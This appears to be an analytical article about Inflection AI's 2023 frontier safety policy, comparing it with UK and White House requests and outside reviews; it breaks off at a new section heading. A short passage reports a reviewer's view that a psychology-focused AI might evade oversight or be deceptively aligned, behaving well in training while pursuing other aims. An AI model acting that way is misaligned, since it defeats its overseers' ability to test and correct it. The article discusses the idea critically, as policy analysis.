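# Inflection AI's Frontier Safety Policy for the 2023 Bletchley Park Summit

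## The UK government's request and the company that answered it

Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* is a short account of safety practices at an American start-up best known for its chatbot, Pi. The company published it at the end of October 2023, just before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, because the UK government had asked leading AI developers to set out their safety policies in nine areas. The document covers all nine, describing what Inflection already did and promising to do more. Five months later, Microsoft hired most of the company's staff, including two of its three founders, so most of the people behind these promises had left.

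### The summit and its subject

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction for participants, described a small meeting of around 100 people from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Their subject was frontier AI, which the government defined as highly capable general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day. Because the definition depends on the most advanced models at the time, a model can be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next.

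The government wanted the summit to focus on two kinds of risk: misuse, such as someone using a model to help with a biological or cyber attack, and loss of control over advanced systems whose behaviour departs from what people intend. It left misinformation, bias and mass automation to other international forums and each country's domestic policy. Neither of the two chosen risks obviously covers the harm a chatbot might do to a lonely or distressed user, which is the danger most relevant to Inflection's own product.

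The request to the companies served the third of the summit's five objectives, which was to identify measures that individual organisations should take to make frontier AI safer.

### What the government asked for

Michelle Donelan, the Technology Secretary, made the request in September 2023, according to the UK government's press release of 27 October, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, which places it "last month". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered in a letter dated 5 October. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces the company's answers.

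The government listed the nine areas on the web page where it gathered the companies' replies, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023):

- **Responsible capability scaling:** deciding in advance which model capabilities would trigger stronger safeguards or a pause.
- **Model evaluations and red teaming:** measuring what a model can do, and deliberately trying to make it behave harmfully.
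- **Model reporting and information sharing:** telling governments, other developers and users what a model can do and where it fails.
- **Security controls including securing model weights:** guarding the company's systems and the learned numbers that make up a trained model, since whoever copies the weights has the model.
- **Reporting structure for vulnerabilities:** giving outsiders a way to report flaws, for instance through a bug bounty, a programme that pays them for doing so.
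- **Identifiers of AI-generated material:** watermarks and similar marks that let people recognise what a model has made or altered.
- **Prioritising research on risks posed by AI:** studying the dangers and sharing the findings.
- **Preventing and monitoring model misuse:** watching how people use a model after release and stopping harmful use.
- **Data input controls and audits:** checking training data and removing material likely to give a model dangerous capabilities.

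On 27 October the government also published a longer paper under the same title, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), or Emerging Processes for short. It sets out practices in each of the nine areas, 42 in all by the count of a group of academics who later used it as a benchmark. Some are demanding. Under responsible capability scaling, a developer would assess risks before it begins to train a model and set thresholds for the level of risk it is willing to accept. It would tie each threshold to observations specific enough that different people with the same information would agree on whether the model had crossed it. It would also commit to particular safeguards at each threshold, and prepare to stop development or deployment if those safeguards were not ready.

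The UK government's request and its list of practices were not binding. The government wrote that it was "not suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies", and left companies to judge which practices applied to them. It described the paper as a menu for a very small number of organisations and warned that some items might prove infeasible or undesirable. It hoped for transparency, since outsiders could compare published policies with the listed practices and with one another.

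In *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policy requests and responses* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI, called most of the nine requests fine but wished they had also called for independent risk assessments. Soares argued that a company's conduct matters and its written answers to a government do not. Matthew Gray, who contributed to the post, added that such a document offers little to evaluate unless the company disputes the questions or gives a plainly foolish answer. Gray thought a serious judgement would have to look at track records. Inflection's was short, since by October 2023 it had had a product on the market for less than six months.

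### Seven companies, one of them late

The seven companies that answered were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All but Inflection did so on 27 October, when the UK government listed "the 6 companies publishing" in the notes to its press release. The Independent named the same six in its report the week before the summit. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, by a Cambridge-led team (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues), counted the 42 practices and scored the same six companies.

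AGORA, an online archive of AI laws and policies, dates Inflection AI's policy to 30 October. MIRI's post of 31 October lists seven companies in its opening paragraph. A footnote calls Inflection "a late addition to the list", which Soares and Gray gave as their reason for not reviewing its policy. The ministerial statement to the House of Commons on 9 November, the UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023), lists all seven in alphabetical order and does not mention that Inflection was added late.

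The UK government's page collecting the replies seems to contradict this, because it is dated 27 October and includes Inflection, with no sign of a later update. Given the press release of the same day, officials most likely added the seventh link later without changing the date. The summit's own website, archived as the UK government's *Policy Updates* (2023), does not settle the question, because its links to Inflection's policy are undated.

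So Inflection probably published on 30 October, but that date rests on a single archive entry. The reason for the delay is unknown. The government may have approached Inflection later than the other companies, or Inflection may have been slow. Inflection may also have written to the government privately beforehand, as Anthropic did. If it published on 30 October, Emerging Processes and six rival answers had already been public for three days, so Inflection could have read Emerging Processes before finishing its reply.

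The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the chair's statement from a session at Bletchley Park on 2 November, lists Inflection among the industry participants, alongside much larger firms such as Google and Meta. According to the UK Parliament statement, participating companies agreed to support independent evaluation and testing of the next iteration of their models.

### Inflection in 2023

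Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in early 2022. Suleyman, the chief executive, had co-founded the London laboratory DeepMind and then been an executive at Google. Simonyan, the chief scientist, had been a researcher at DeepMind. Hoffman was a venture capitalist and a co-founder of LinkedIn. They set the company up as a public benefit corporation, an American legal form in which directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests.

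Inflection AI raised $225 million in its first round, which included Microsoft, and announced another $1.3 billion in June 2023 from Microsoft, Hoffman, Bill Gates, Eric Schmidt and the chip maker Nvidia. The Decoder's *Inflection raises $1.3 billion from Microsoft, Nvidia, and others for generative AI* (2023) put the company's valuation at $4 billion. BNN Bloomberg's *Inflection AI raises $1.3 billion from Reid Hoffman, Bill Gates and Nvidia* noted that Inflection did not disclose how much of the new funding came in forms other than cash, such as computing credits. Inflection was building a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 processors with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave, which it called the largest AI cluster in the world.

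Inflection had only about 70 employees in March 2024, when Microsoft hired most of them. A company of roughly that size had to staff every safety team and monitoring rota in its October 2023 response.

Inflection had one consumer product, Pi (short for "personal intelligence"), a free chatbot launched in May 2023 and available on the web, through a phone app or by text message. Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, in *DeepMind cofounder's new A.I. chatbot is a good listener* (2023), reported that Pi answered briefly and sympathetically, asked questions back, and remembered at least 100 turns of conversation with a user. It could do little besides converse, and did not write code, school essays or marketing plans. Suleyman presented these limits as a safety feature, telling Kahn that a system not designed for generality was more constrained and "hopefully a little bit more safe as a result". Short replies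 gave Pi less opportunity to go wrong, and Inflection had studied how people got round the safeguards of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard before releasing Pi. Suleyman also said that Pi would tell users it was not a therapist, and would urge them to seek professional help if they seemed likely to harm themselves or others. Kahn heard these assurances from Suleyman, the chief executive, in an interview and a demonstration, and did not report any test of them.

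Inflection built the models behind Pi itself, which put it in the same group as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Decoder reported that Inflection-1, the company's first language model, was said to be on a par with GPT-3.5. OpenAI had by then released the stronger GPT-4, so Inflection's public model fell short of the government's definition of frontier AI. The case for including the company in the request therefore has to rest on what it was about to build with 22,000 processors and on its earlier appearance with the other six companies at the White House.

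### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023 President Biden convened seven companies to announce voluntary promises about AI safety. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) names Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, the same group that answered the British request three months later. The UK government said that six of its nine areas came from what leading companies had committed to in July. It added responsible capability scaling, misuse monitoring and data controls.

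The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments and a clause limiting their scope. Commitments that mention particular models cover only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The table shows which commitments include that limit in their detailed wording and pairs each commitment with the British area closest in subject.

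| White House commitment | Limited to models beyond the July 2023 frontier? | Closest of the nine areas |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by internal and external red-teaming | Yes | Model evaluations and red teaming |
| Share information on risks with companies and governments | No | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Yes | Security controls |
| Reward outsiders who find and report flaws | Yes | Reporting structure for vulnerabilities |
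| Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Yes | Identifiers of AI-generated material |
| Report capabilities and limitations publicly | Yes | Model reporting and information sharing |
| Prioritise research on societal risks | No | Prioritising research on risks |
| Build frontier AI that helps with society's greatest challenges | No | None |

Read strictly, five of the eight commitments did not apply to any model Inflection had released by July, since a model comparable to GPT-3.5 was far below the threshold. But Inflection read them more broadly. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), its announcement of the same day, the company summed up the first commitment as "Challenge and red-team everything" and said that its safety team was already testing its models continuously, with outside experts. Its October response reports progress since July, including on a bug bounty, and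 never invokes the scope clause. It is therefore fair to hold the company to the broader reading.

The July announcement was warmer in tone than the White House text and in places more specific. Inflection AI said its founders had started the company because of safety, and complained that the field had been stuck in meetings, journals and opinion pieces. It pointed to a list of its product's known limitations, already public on its safety page. It said a paper exploring the safety of its systems in more detail was forthcoming, but gave no date. It also said it would share with companies and governments its key findings about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. It promised further safety publications and "a number of significant collaborations" soon, and called for a law to keep chatbots out of electioneering.

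Inflection described the commitments as a first step and hoped comprehensive regulation would follow. Under the White House text, the companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues took effect, and the text has no provision for a signatory that loses its staff.

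## What Inflection said it did and what it promised

The October response is roughly 2,000 words long, with a short passage on each of the nine areas. Inflection AI usually described what it already did, then a "next phase" or a "next milestone", so the tense of each claim matters. The table separates the practices that Inflection said were in place in October 2023 from work it had begun and work it said it would do later.

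| Status in October 2023 | Practice | Detail or date that Inflection gave |
|---|---|---|
| In place | Safety team whose tests can bar a launch | Independent of product and technical teams |
| In place | Review of all training data | Legal team together with the chief executive |
| In place | Round-the-clock monitoring of users | "Tripwire" alerts to on-call staff |
| In place | Closed pilot bug bounty | Running since some point after July 2023 |
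| In place | Public safety page | Online since launch |
| Under way | Red-teaming by specialists | Mental health and biosecurity first, then a wider range of weapons risks |
| Under way | Language models that spot misuse | Experimental |
| Under way | Safety documentation for each new model | Process in preparation |
| Promised | Public bug bounty | Before the end of 2023 |
| Promised | Research on the psychology of personal AI | "As we enter 2024" |
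| Promised | Work towards an international panel on AI safety | "In the coming months" |
| Promised | Work towards common industry rules for AI bug bounties | "In the coming months" |
| Promised | Technical safety paper | No date |

Almost all the evidence for the practices Inflection said it had in place comes from the company itself. The safety page is a partial exception, because outside researchers recorded some of its contents.

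### Practices in place

Inflection was most specific about who could stop a release. It said an in-house safety team reviewed each candidate model before launch, and a model that failed the company's standards could not be released. It said the team could also delay a launch or scrap a feature when colleagues objected. Inflection called this "iterate and launch", in contrast to the industry's habit of releasing a product first and fixing it afterwards.

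Inflection specified who held the veto and what would trigger it, which makes this more than a statement of values. But it did not say whom the safety team reported to. In a company of about 70 people, everyone was probably close to Suleyman, the chief executive, and Inflection did not say what would happen if he wanted to launch a model that the team had failed. The standards it mentioned cover harmful information, hateful or discriminatory conduct and explicit content. It gave no pass marks and no example of a launch that the team had blocked, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had ever used the veto.

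The passage on training data is also specific about who made decisions but vague about their criteria. Inflection's lawyers and its chief executive reviewed all data for pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, and for the later stages that refine it, to decide whether to use the data and on what terms. This review suits questions of copyright and privacy better than the UK government's concern with dangerous capabilities, and Inflection did not mention its safety team in it. Inflection said that it trained mainly on public datasets that other developers also use, but did not list them. Inflection AI's technical memo *Inflection-1* (2023), published that June, had described the dataset as proprietary. The only public document Inflection cited on data was its privacy policy, which covers what users type into Pi after release.

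Inflection AI said it monitored for misuse at all hours. Automatic tripwires sent unusual behaviour, such as systematic attempts to defeat the model's safeguards, directly to on-call safety staff, who had authority to block the users responsible. Periodic reviews checked the live system's safety.

Inflection probably meant automatic alerts with someone on call when it described its monitoring as round-the-clock. That would need fewer people than a permanently staffed desk, which takes more than four full-time people to run day and night, and Inflection was a small company. An outside reader guessed in the forum post *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, online by mid-August 2023, that fewer than five people there worked on safety. The guess was based on LinkedIn, where none of about 40 employees gave AI safety at Inflection as their job, though the writer acknowledged that safety staff might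 call themselves technical staff.

The bug bounty, a closed pilot, was new since July. Inflection AI had invited security researchers to look for ordinary flaws in its data and infrastructure and for flaws in the model, such as new kinds of prompt that get round its safeguards. It said the pilot had already helped its safety team fix problems faster, but gave no count of researchers, reports or payments. The UK government had asked in Emerging Processes for a clear and publicly described way for outsiders to report flaws. A closed pilot cannot meet that standard because only invited researchers can take part, so the promise of a public programme is one of the more important ones in the response.

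### The safety page

Inflection AI described the safety page as a candid, non-technical account of how it wrote its policies, trained its models to follow them and monitored the results. The company said it reviewed and updated the text, including the list of known limitations, from time to time. Its current website is little help in checking this account. For example, Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* is dated December 2025 and covers how Pi responds to suicidal users, as a California law on companion chatbots requires.

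Some independent evidence of what Inflection said survives in *Foundation Model Transparency Reports* (2024), a proposal for standard disclosures by AI developers. It includes a sample report assembled from good examples at nine developers. The entry on limitations uses Inflection-1, the model behind Pi, and lists hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), bias and limited support for languages other than English. The sample report also cites a "review and improvement" part of Inflection's safety policy. On monitoring, it quotes the company on automated checks that showed "where our models might be failing to meet our safety policy".

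The sample uses scores from *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, 2023), published on 19 October 2023. Inflection had therefore probably disclosed these things before it answered the UK government, which fits its claim that the page already existed.

Almost any language model of 2023 had all three of the recorded limitations, and none is specific to a product that people might confide in for months. The full list may have been longer, since the researchers introduced their summary with the word "include". They also wondered how Inflection had identified the limitations, which suggests that the company had published little about its method.

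According to *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab*, the page did not mention existential or catastrophic risks in August 2023. Inflection's October response did discuss biosecurity and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

### Work under way and promises for later

Inflection AI wrote that red-teaming was "the engine at the heart" of evaluation and that it was building teams of outside specialists to do more of it. Mental health professionals had helped to check how its models handled sensitive or difficult conversations. This testing best fits Pi, whose users were more likely to discuss personal troubles than plans for a weapon. A separate effort looked at whether the models posed a biosecurity risk. Inflection did not name the specialists, describe their methods or report what they found, and it is unclear from its wording whether the biosecurity work had finished.

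Inflection's work on documentation was at an earlier stage. The company supported model cards, which are short standard summaries of what a model can do and how its developer tested it, and said it was setting up a process to release safety documentation with every new model. It gave no date, but people could check whether it had kept the promise when it released its next model.

The technical safety paper is the oldest promise in the response. In its June memo, Inflection AI reported capability benchmarks over seven pages. Inflection-1 scored 72.7 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, against 70.0 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5. These results were for the underlying model, before the training that turned it into Pi. The company said that its safety work was part of that later training and that it would describe the work "in a separate memo". It repeated the promise in July, and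 in October called the paper the "next milestone". None of these three promises, made over a little more than four months, included a date, and the October response cites no published safety results that could substitute for the paper.

Inflection AI launched Pi well before it had done the psychological research it promised. The company believed that a personal AI could be an empathetic companion that helps someone grow "over a period of years or even decades", and it accepted that doing this well required an understanding of the risks grounded in psychology and sociology. In October, five months after Pi's launch, it was still hiring the team to do this research, yet it expected to release findings around the turn of the year. By then the team could review existing literature or report early data on how people used Pi, but it could not have learned much about effects over years.

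Inflection's only promise with a firm deadline was to open its bug bounty before the end of 2023. This was also easy to check, because a public bounty has to be visible to work. But Inflection wrote only that it intended to open the programme "more widely to the public", which could describe a larger pilot.

The proposed international panel on AI safety would gather consistent, rigorous data on the state of the field, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. Inflection promised only to keep pursuing the idea, since the decision lay with governments. Suleyman had already argued for such a body in articles in the Financial Times and Foreign Affairs. Inflection AI's *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* cites those articles. That statement dates from about 30 October and already refers readers to the companies' summit policies.

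### Capability scaling compared with Emerging Processes

On responsible capability scaling, Inflection AI described a "disciplined, phased approach" in which it would steadily increase the scale of its models and check that they were safe at each step. It did not define a step, name any capability that would trigger stronger safeguards, or give any condition for pausing development. The only stated consequence of a failed test was that the model would not launch.

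That check comes later than the pre-training risk assessment the UK government had recommended. A dangerous model can do harm if someone steals or leaks it, even if the developer never launches it. Inflection shared the worry about leaks and said it therefore tested models under high security. It did not conclude that some models might be too risky to train until better protection was in place. Emerging Processes also suggests having the board approve a scaling policy, making named individuals accountable for the main decisions and letting outsiders verify that the company follows the policy. Inflection mentioned outside red-teamers but nobody who would check its decisions.

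Even without a settled science of dangerous capabilities, Inflection AI could have set a rough training-compute threshold and said which tests a model at that level must pass before the company trained a larger one. Its June memo had already used a similar threshold to sort language models into two classes, with the boundary at the training compute of Google's PaLM 540B, roughly ten times that of GPT-3. The size of the jump from one model to the next also mattered. *Inflection.ai is a major AGI lab* interprets a remark as meaning that Inflection planned to build models 10 or 100 times the size of GPT-4 within 18 months, but notes that the "we" in the remark might have meant humanity in general.

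Inflection had good reason to set thresholds. They are meant to settle in advance what happens with models that do not exist yet, and Inflection planned to train larger ones. It also described its own safety rules as rules for frontier AI. The omission still has a reasonable defence, because the UK government wrote that it had designed the scaling practices for frontier AI and not for less capable systems. Inflection-1 was one of those less capable systems, and a chatbot that does not write code has little need for an emergency pause plan.

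### Model weights and the case for secrecy

The heading of Inflection AI's security passage mentions model weights, but the text below it does not. Inflection referred to limits on access to data and code, technical safeguards against intruders and the bug bounty. It said it could not disclose all its measures for security reasons, but that they were "competitive with the best standards in the field". It did not specify those standards, so a reader could not check the comparison.

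A company has some reason to keep the details of its defences secret, since they would help an attacker, and the UK government itself suggested that developers might share their cybersecurity measures directly with security agencies. But much of what the government listed under security is broad enough to confirm in public. An attacker gains little from learning that a company screens staff who handle sensitive assets or has a plan for responding to a breach. Inflection could also have said that it had briefed an agency or hired an auditor, which would have reassured readers without exposing its defences.

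Other companies did disclose measures of this kind. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, examined what signatories had made public by the end of 2024. They accepted that disclosing everything about weight security could undermine it, but every measure they looked for had been disclosed by at least one company. Anthropic described a programme against insider threats, and OpenAI and Microsoft described secure research environments with access controls. Some of these disclosures may postdate October 2023, so they are better evidence of what a company can safely publish than of what was normal at the time.

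Wang and colleagues noted that Inflection's restrictions covered data and code but not weights specifically. An engineer might well count weights as data, and the omission doesn't prove that Inflection left them unprotected. Still, protecting weights was the only measure the government included in the name of this area, and Inflection could have confirmed in one sentence that it limited access to them without revealing anything sensitive.

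### Identifying AI-generated material

Inflection AI said that watermarking needed common standards across the industry and that it was talking to other companies about them. It described no tool of its own, partly because it had little to mark. Wang and colleagues recorded that its flagship models did not generate audio or images, the only material that the White House commitment on identification covers.

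But Emerging Processes also covers text, which the UK government admitted is particularly hard to watermark. A developer can make a model slightly favour certain words, in a pattern that readers miss and a detector picks up, but another model can remove the pattern by paraphrasing. The government therefore recommended research and experiments. It also suggested that developers explore databases of model output, which third parties could search to find out whether a passage came from a particular model. Inflection mentioned neither idea. It singled out one use of watermarks, which was to help prevent synthetic sexual imagery as part of its work on child safety. That is a serious problem, but a text-only model cannot cause it directly.

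Inflection AI went further in its G7 statement than in its own policy. It declared support for every item in a code that calls on developers to deploy watermarking or similar techniques "where technically feasible" and to safeguard against insider threats. The October response contains no plan for either.

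## How outside reviewers scored Inflection

Two groups ranked the companies' summit policies within days of publication, and both left Inflection out. The Cambridge-led team, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, scored each policy on 42 practices, giving two points for each practice it met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent of the possible 84 points, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft (75 each), OpenAI (74), Amazon (58) and Meta (48). The team made its scoring spreadsheet public so that readers could try different scores, but in November 2025 the team's page still covered only those six companies.

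Inflection's score can only be guessed, but the team's comments on other companies give some clues. DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost most of their marks on responsible capability scaling, because only Anthropic had published a scaling policy. Inflection's "phased approach", which had no thresholds, would hardly have done better. Inflection might have earned some credit on data for requiring its lawyers and chief executive to review all training data. The team praised DeepMind for a similar rule that staff submit a request to a dedicated data team before using data for research. The nearest comparison is probably Amazon, because the reviewers called its answer short and less detailed than the others.

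In the MIRI post, Soares ranked Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, followed by DeepMind, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. Gray used the same order but tied Anthropic and OpenAI. Soares and Gray applied a stricter test than the Cambridge-led team, which checked the policies only against the government's list. Soares thought none of the policies were adequate and would have given all six an F. Despite the different tests, both reviews put Anthropic at or near the top, Amazon fifth and Meta last.

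The middle of the ranking was less stable. Soares at first placed Microsoft above DeepMind, but changed the order after Gray pointed out that DeepMind mentioned bioweapons while Microsoft never raised catastrophic risks. Inflection's response discusses biological, chemical and nuclear risks, so it would have passed that test.

### Gray's comment on Inflection

Gray later read Inflection's response and commented on it under the post. Gray thought Inflection said "the right things about red teaming and security and so on" but did not seriously address the risks of its own product. An AI that specialises in human psychology, and in persuading people to change what they think and do, can be used for good or bad. Gray also thought such an AI was especially likely to evade oversight and had a high potential for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other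 aims. The response mentioned no research on these risks, and Gray concluded that this type of AI "probably shouldn't be made until much later".

Gray quoted the promise of psychological research, but Inflection AI had not named any risks for it to study. The response does not discuss emotional dependence or a chatbot's power to persuade. The mental health professionals who helped with red-teaming looked at sensitive and difficult conversations. That is a narrower subject, because a chatbot can handle a crisis well and still encourage someone to rely on it too much.

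So Gray was right about the omission. The claim that a psychological AI is more likely to go rogue is harder to assess, because the comment is short and gives no argument for it. A model that reads people well might be better at fooling its testers. But Pi could do little besides talk, which limits what it could do if it escaped oversight. One reader also objected that every company at the summit was heavily invested in psychological AI. If so, the worry is not specific to Inflection. A commercial companion could also learn to keep its users talking without going rogue, and the response does not address this more ordinary danger either.

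### Eleven points out of thirty

Wang and colleagues scored Inflection against the White House commitments rather than the nine areas. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and applied them to 16 companies. Two of the researchers scored every company separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, and the whole group discussed the rest.

Inflection received 11 points, or 36.7 per cent, the same as Adobe and Stability AI. Only Apple scored lower. The other six companies that signed in July 2023 scored between 67 per cent (Amazon and Meta) and 83 per cent (OpenAI), so Inflection was last in its group by 30 percentage points.

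| Commitment | Inflection's points | What decided the score |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 0 of 3 | Too little detail about the testing and the risks it covered |
| Information sharing | 1 of 4 | Membership of the US AI Safety Institute Consortium |
| Security of model weights | 0 of 3 | No measures specific to weights |
| Reports from outsiders | 1 of 2 | Closed pilot bug bounty |
| Identifying AI-generated audio and images | 4 of 4 | Inflection's models make neither |
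| Public reporting | 3 of 7 | Capabilities, limitations and prohibited uses |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | A safety team with real authority, and work on child safety |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | No evidence found |

The four points for audio and images do not reflect Inflection's safety work. Without those indicators, the company has 7 points out of 26, or 27 per cent. Anthropic received the same four points for the same reason, but excluding the indicators would lower its score only from 80 to 77 per cent.

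Four of the remaining seven points cite the October response itself: bug bounty, list of limitations, safety team and child safety. The child safety point also cites a document from Thorn, a child-protection organisation. The limitations point has particularly weak support, because the response only mentions that a list exists on the safety page.

Inflection's most flattering point was for its safety team, since Google was the only other company to receive it and OpenAI and Anthropic did not. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that a company gave a named team the resources and authority to deal with risks, and Inflection had written that its team could stop a launch and block malicious users. Those claims are specific and go further than what most companies had published, but the only evidence for them is Inflection's own statement.

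The reviewers scored every company only on what it had disclosed about itself. They excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis, partly so that each company controlled its own score. They acknowledged that this method could miss promises a company had kept without publishing any evidence, since only the commitment on public reporting required disclosure. A company can also earn a point for a practice that it has exaggerated or since abandoned.

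There was a serious possibility that Inflection had abandoned its policy. The scores were meant to describe each company at the end of 2024, when Inflection's flagship model was Inflection 3.0, but four of its points relied on a document from October 2023. Most of its staff had left in between, which the scoring method could not take into account because it excluded press reports.

A score like this can still show what a company has been willing to disclose, and in how much detail, but it is much better evidence that a disclosure is missing than that a safeguard works. Wang and colleagues also report that MIT Technology Review contacted all seven original signatories on the first anniversary of the commitments, and only Inflection did not respond.

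### Was the scoring fair?

Some of the indicators put a small company at a disadvantage. The White House had asked companies either to set up a bounty for flaws in their models or to add AI to a bounty they already ran. Wang and colleagues made each option a separate indicator. Inflection had no earlier bounty to extend, so it lost a point, even though the commitment did not require companies to do both.

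The red-teaming scores are also debatable. Stability AI earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in a public event, the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge. Inflection had commissioned outside experts but did not earn the point because it gave too little information about their work. The reviewers cited Inflection's July announcement for that judgement. The company's October response adds the mental health professionals and the biosecurity effort, but it probably still falls short of the reviewers' standard, which required a description of what the external team did.

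The scoring was lenient elsewhere. The criteria for the bounty point call for enough public information to judge the programme and learn how to take part, and a closed pilot offers little such information. But leniency may be unavoidable with a promise this vague. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the commitments, quotes Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher and one of the Cambridge-led reviewers, as saying that even a bounty excluding many problems with models "arguably complies with the commitment". The bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta left out jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Inflection's pilot included them, by its own account, so it covered more kinds of flaw than those larger programmes while admitting fewer people.

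Comparing Inflection with Meta gives a rough idea of how much the rubric's quirks matter. Meta scored on eleven indicators that Inflection missed, and Inflection scored on two that Meta missed. Two of Meta's eleven came from belonging to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Inflection had not joined. Another came from having an older bug bounty, and two came from a climate partnership and free AI courses, which are easier for a giant company to provide.

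That leaves six indicators on which Meta had published something relevant and Inflection had not: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, appropriate uses, safety evaluations, safety research and privacy. So Inflection's size explains part of the gap but not most of it. Wang and colleagues found no published safety evaluations, no results of adversarial testing and no discussion of societal risks. Inflection's promised technical safety paper would have been the natural place for all three.

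### Testing the reporting channel

Unlike the other reviewers, Adam Jones examined how outsiders could report flaws to companies that had made the American or British commitments, then sent test reports to see whether the channels worked. Jones's February 2024 assessment, which Wang and colleagues list among related work, covered both ordinary security holes and flaws in the models.

Inflection scored 16 out of 20, fifth among 16 entries. Google and Nvidia received full marks. Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which Jones scored separately from Google, each received 18. Inflection finished ahead of Meta (14), Anthropic (13) and OpenAI (12), all of which scored well above it in the later review of the White House commitments.

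The standard was not high. Jones calculated that a company could earn 17 points just by listing a contact email address and answering messages. Inflection scored slightly less than that, and most of the other companies scored lower. The test was also one person's assessment of one of the nine areas, and it did not measure whether companies fixed the flaws people reported.

Still, Jones's test is evidence about conduct, which Soares had asked for. It also weakens the earlier criticism of Inflection's closed bounty. A company can accept reports without paying for them, and a score of 16 suggests that outsiders not invited to the pilot had a reasonable way to reach Inflection. The date also matters, because Jones ran the test about a month before most of the staff left.

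### What Inflection disclosed before the summit

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Bommasani and colleagues, gives a baseline from before the October response. It scored ten developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators, using information public by 15 September 2023. Inflection-1 scored 21, and the average was 37. *A new Stanford index to assess the transparency of leading AI models* lists only Amazon's Titan Text below it, with 12.

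The index has three parts, and Inflection's results in them were very uneven:

- **Building the model (0 of 32):** Inflection earned nothing for disclosures about data, human labour, computing power or training methods. Amazon and AI21 Labs also scored zero.
- **The model itself (7 of 33):** it received credit for basic facts, such as what the model could do and where it fell short, but none of the seven points on risks.
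- **Distribution and use (14 of 35):** this was close to the average of 15.7.

Inflection scored best on the rules for its live product. Only Inflection and Stability AI explained how they might enforce limits on their models' behaviour, and only Inflection and OpenAI let users appeal against a decision that they had broken the rules. Inflection was also one of five developers to disclose some way of monitoring how people used their models. These disclosures came weeks before the government's list of practices, which makes it less likely that Inflection invented its answers on monitoring and enforcement for the summit.

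The index also helps explain why outside reviewers had so little evidence of their own and had to rely on Inflection's descriptions of how its model behaved. Bommasani and colleagues found that Inflection was the only one of the ten developers that did not offer black-box access, which lets outsiders send a model inputs and study its outputs without seeing its inner workings. People could chat with Pi, but researchers had no direct access to the model behind it. Inflection was also the only developer that did not earn the point for third-party evaluation of its model's limitations.

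Inflection was among eight developers that disputed some of their scores. On average, they each challenged almost nine scores and gained just over one point. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the average score rose from 37 to 58 in the May 2024 edition, for which companies prepared standardised reports and disclosed new information. Developers were therefore able to publish much of the information that the first edition found missing.

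### Why the rankings differ

The table shows how the seven companies that answered the UK government did in each exercise that produced a number.

| Company | Summit policies, 2023 | Transparency Index, 2023 (of 100) | Reporting test, 2024 (of 20) | White House commitments, to end of 2024 (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 58% | 12 | 6 | 20 |
| Anthropic | 82% | 36 | 13 | 24 |
| Google | 75% (DeepMind) | 40 | 20 (DeepMind: 18) | 23 |
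| Inflection | Not scored | 21 | 16 | 11 |
| Meta | 48% | 54 | 14 | 20 |
| Microsoft | 75% | Not scored | 18 | 22 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 48 | 12 | 25 |

Meta's scores depended most clearly on what each review measured. It came top of the Transparency Index, partly because it had let anyone download its Llama 2 model and had documented how it built it. It lost marks for the same openness in the review of summit policies, because the government wanted companies to secure their weights and monitor misuse. Amazon had published very little about its Titan model in 2023 but scored well on the White House commitments, because the reviewers looked at a newer model and at the company's wider programmes.

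Inflection's results depend just as much on what the reviewers measured. It did well when Jones asked whether a company would deal with a report from a stranger, which a small team can do. Reviewers who counted published documents scored it poorly because it had a short list of policies, one technical memo and no detailed test results. Gray checked whether the company said sensible things about red-teaming and found that it did. Wang and colleagues wanted to know who had tested what, and gave Inflection no points for red-teaming.

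The scores also consistently show that Inflection told outsiders a fair amount about how it ran Pi from day to day, including who could block users and how it enforced its rules. It disclosed much less about how it had built and tested the underlying model. Those priorities are plausible for a company with one consumer chatbot, but the UK government asked mostly about the model.

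## What became of the practices after October 2023

### Microsoft hires the team

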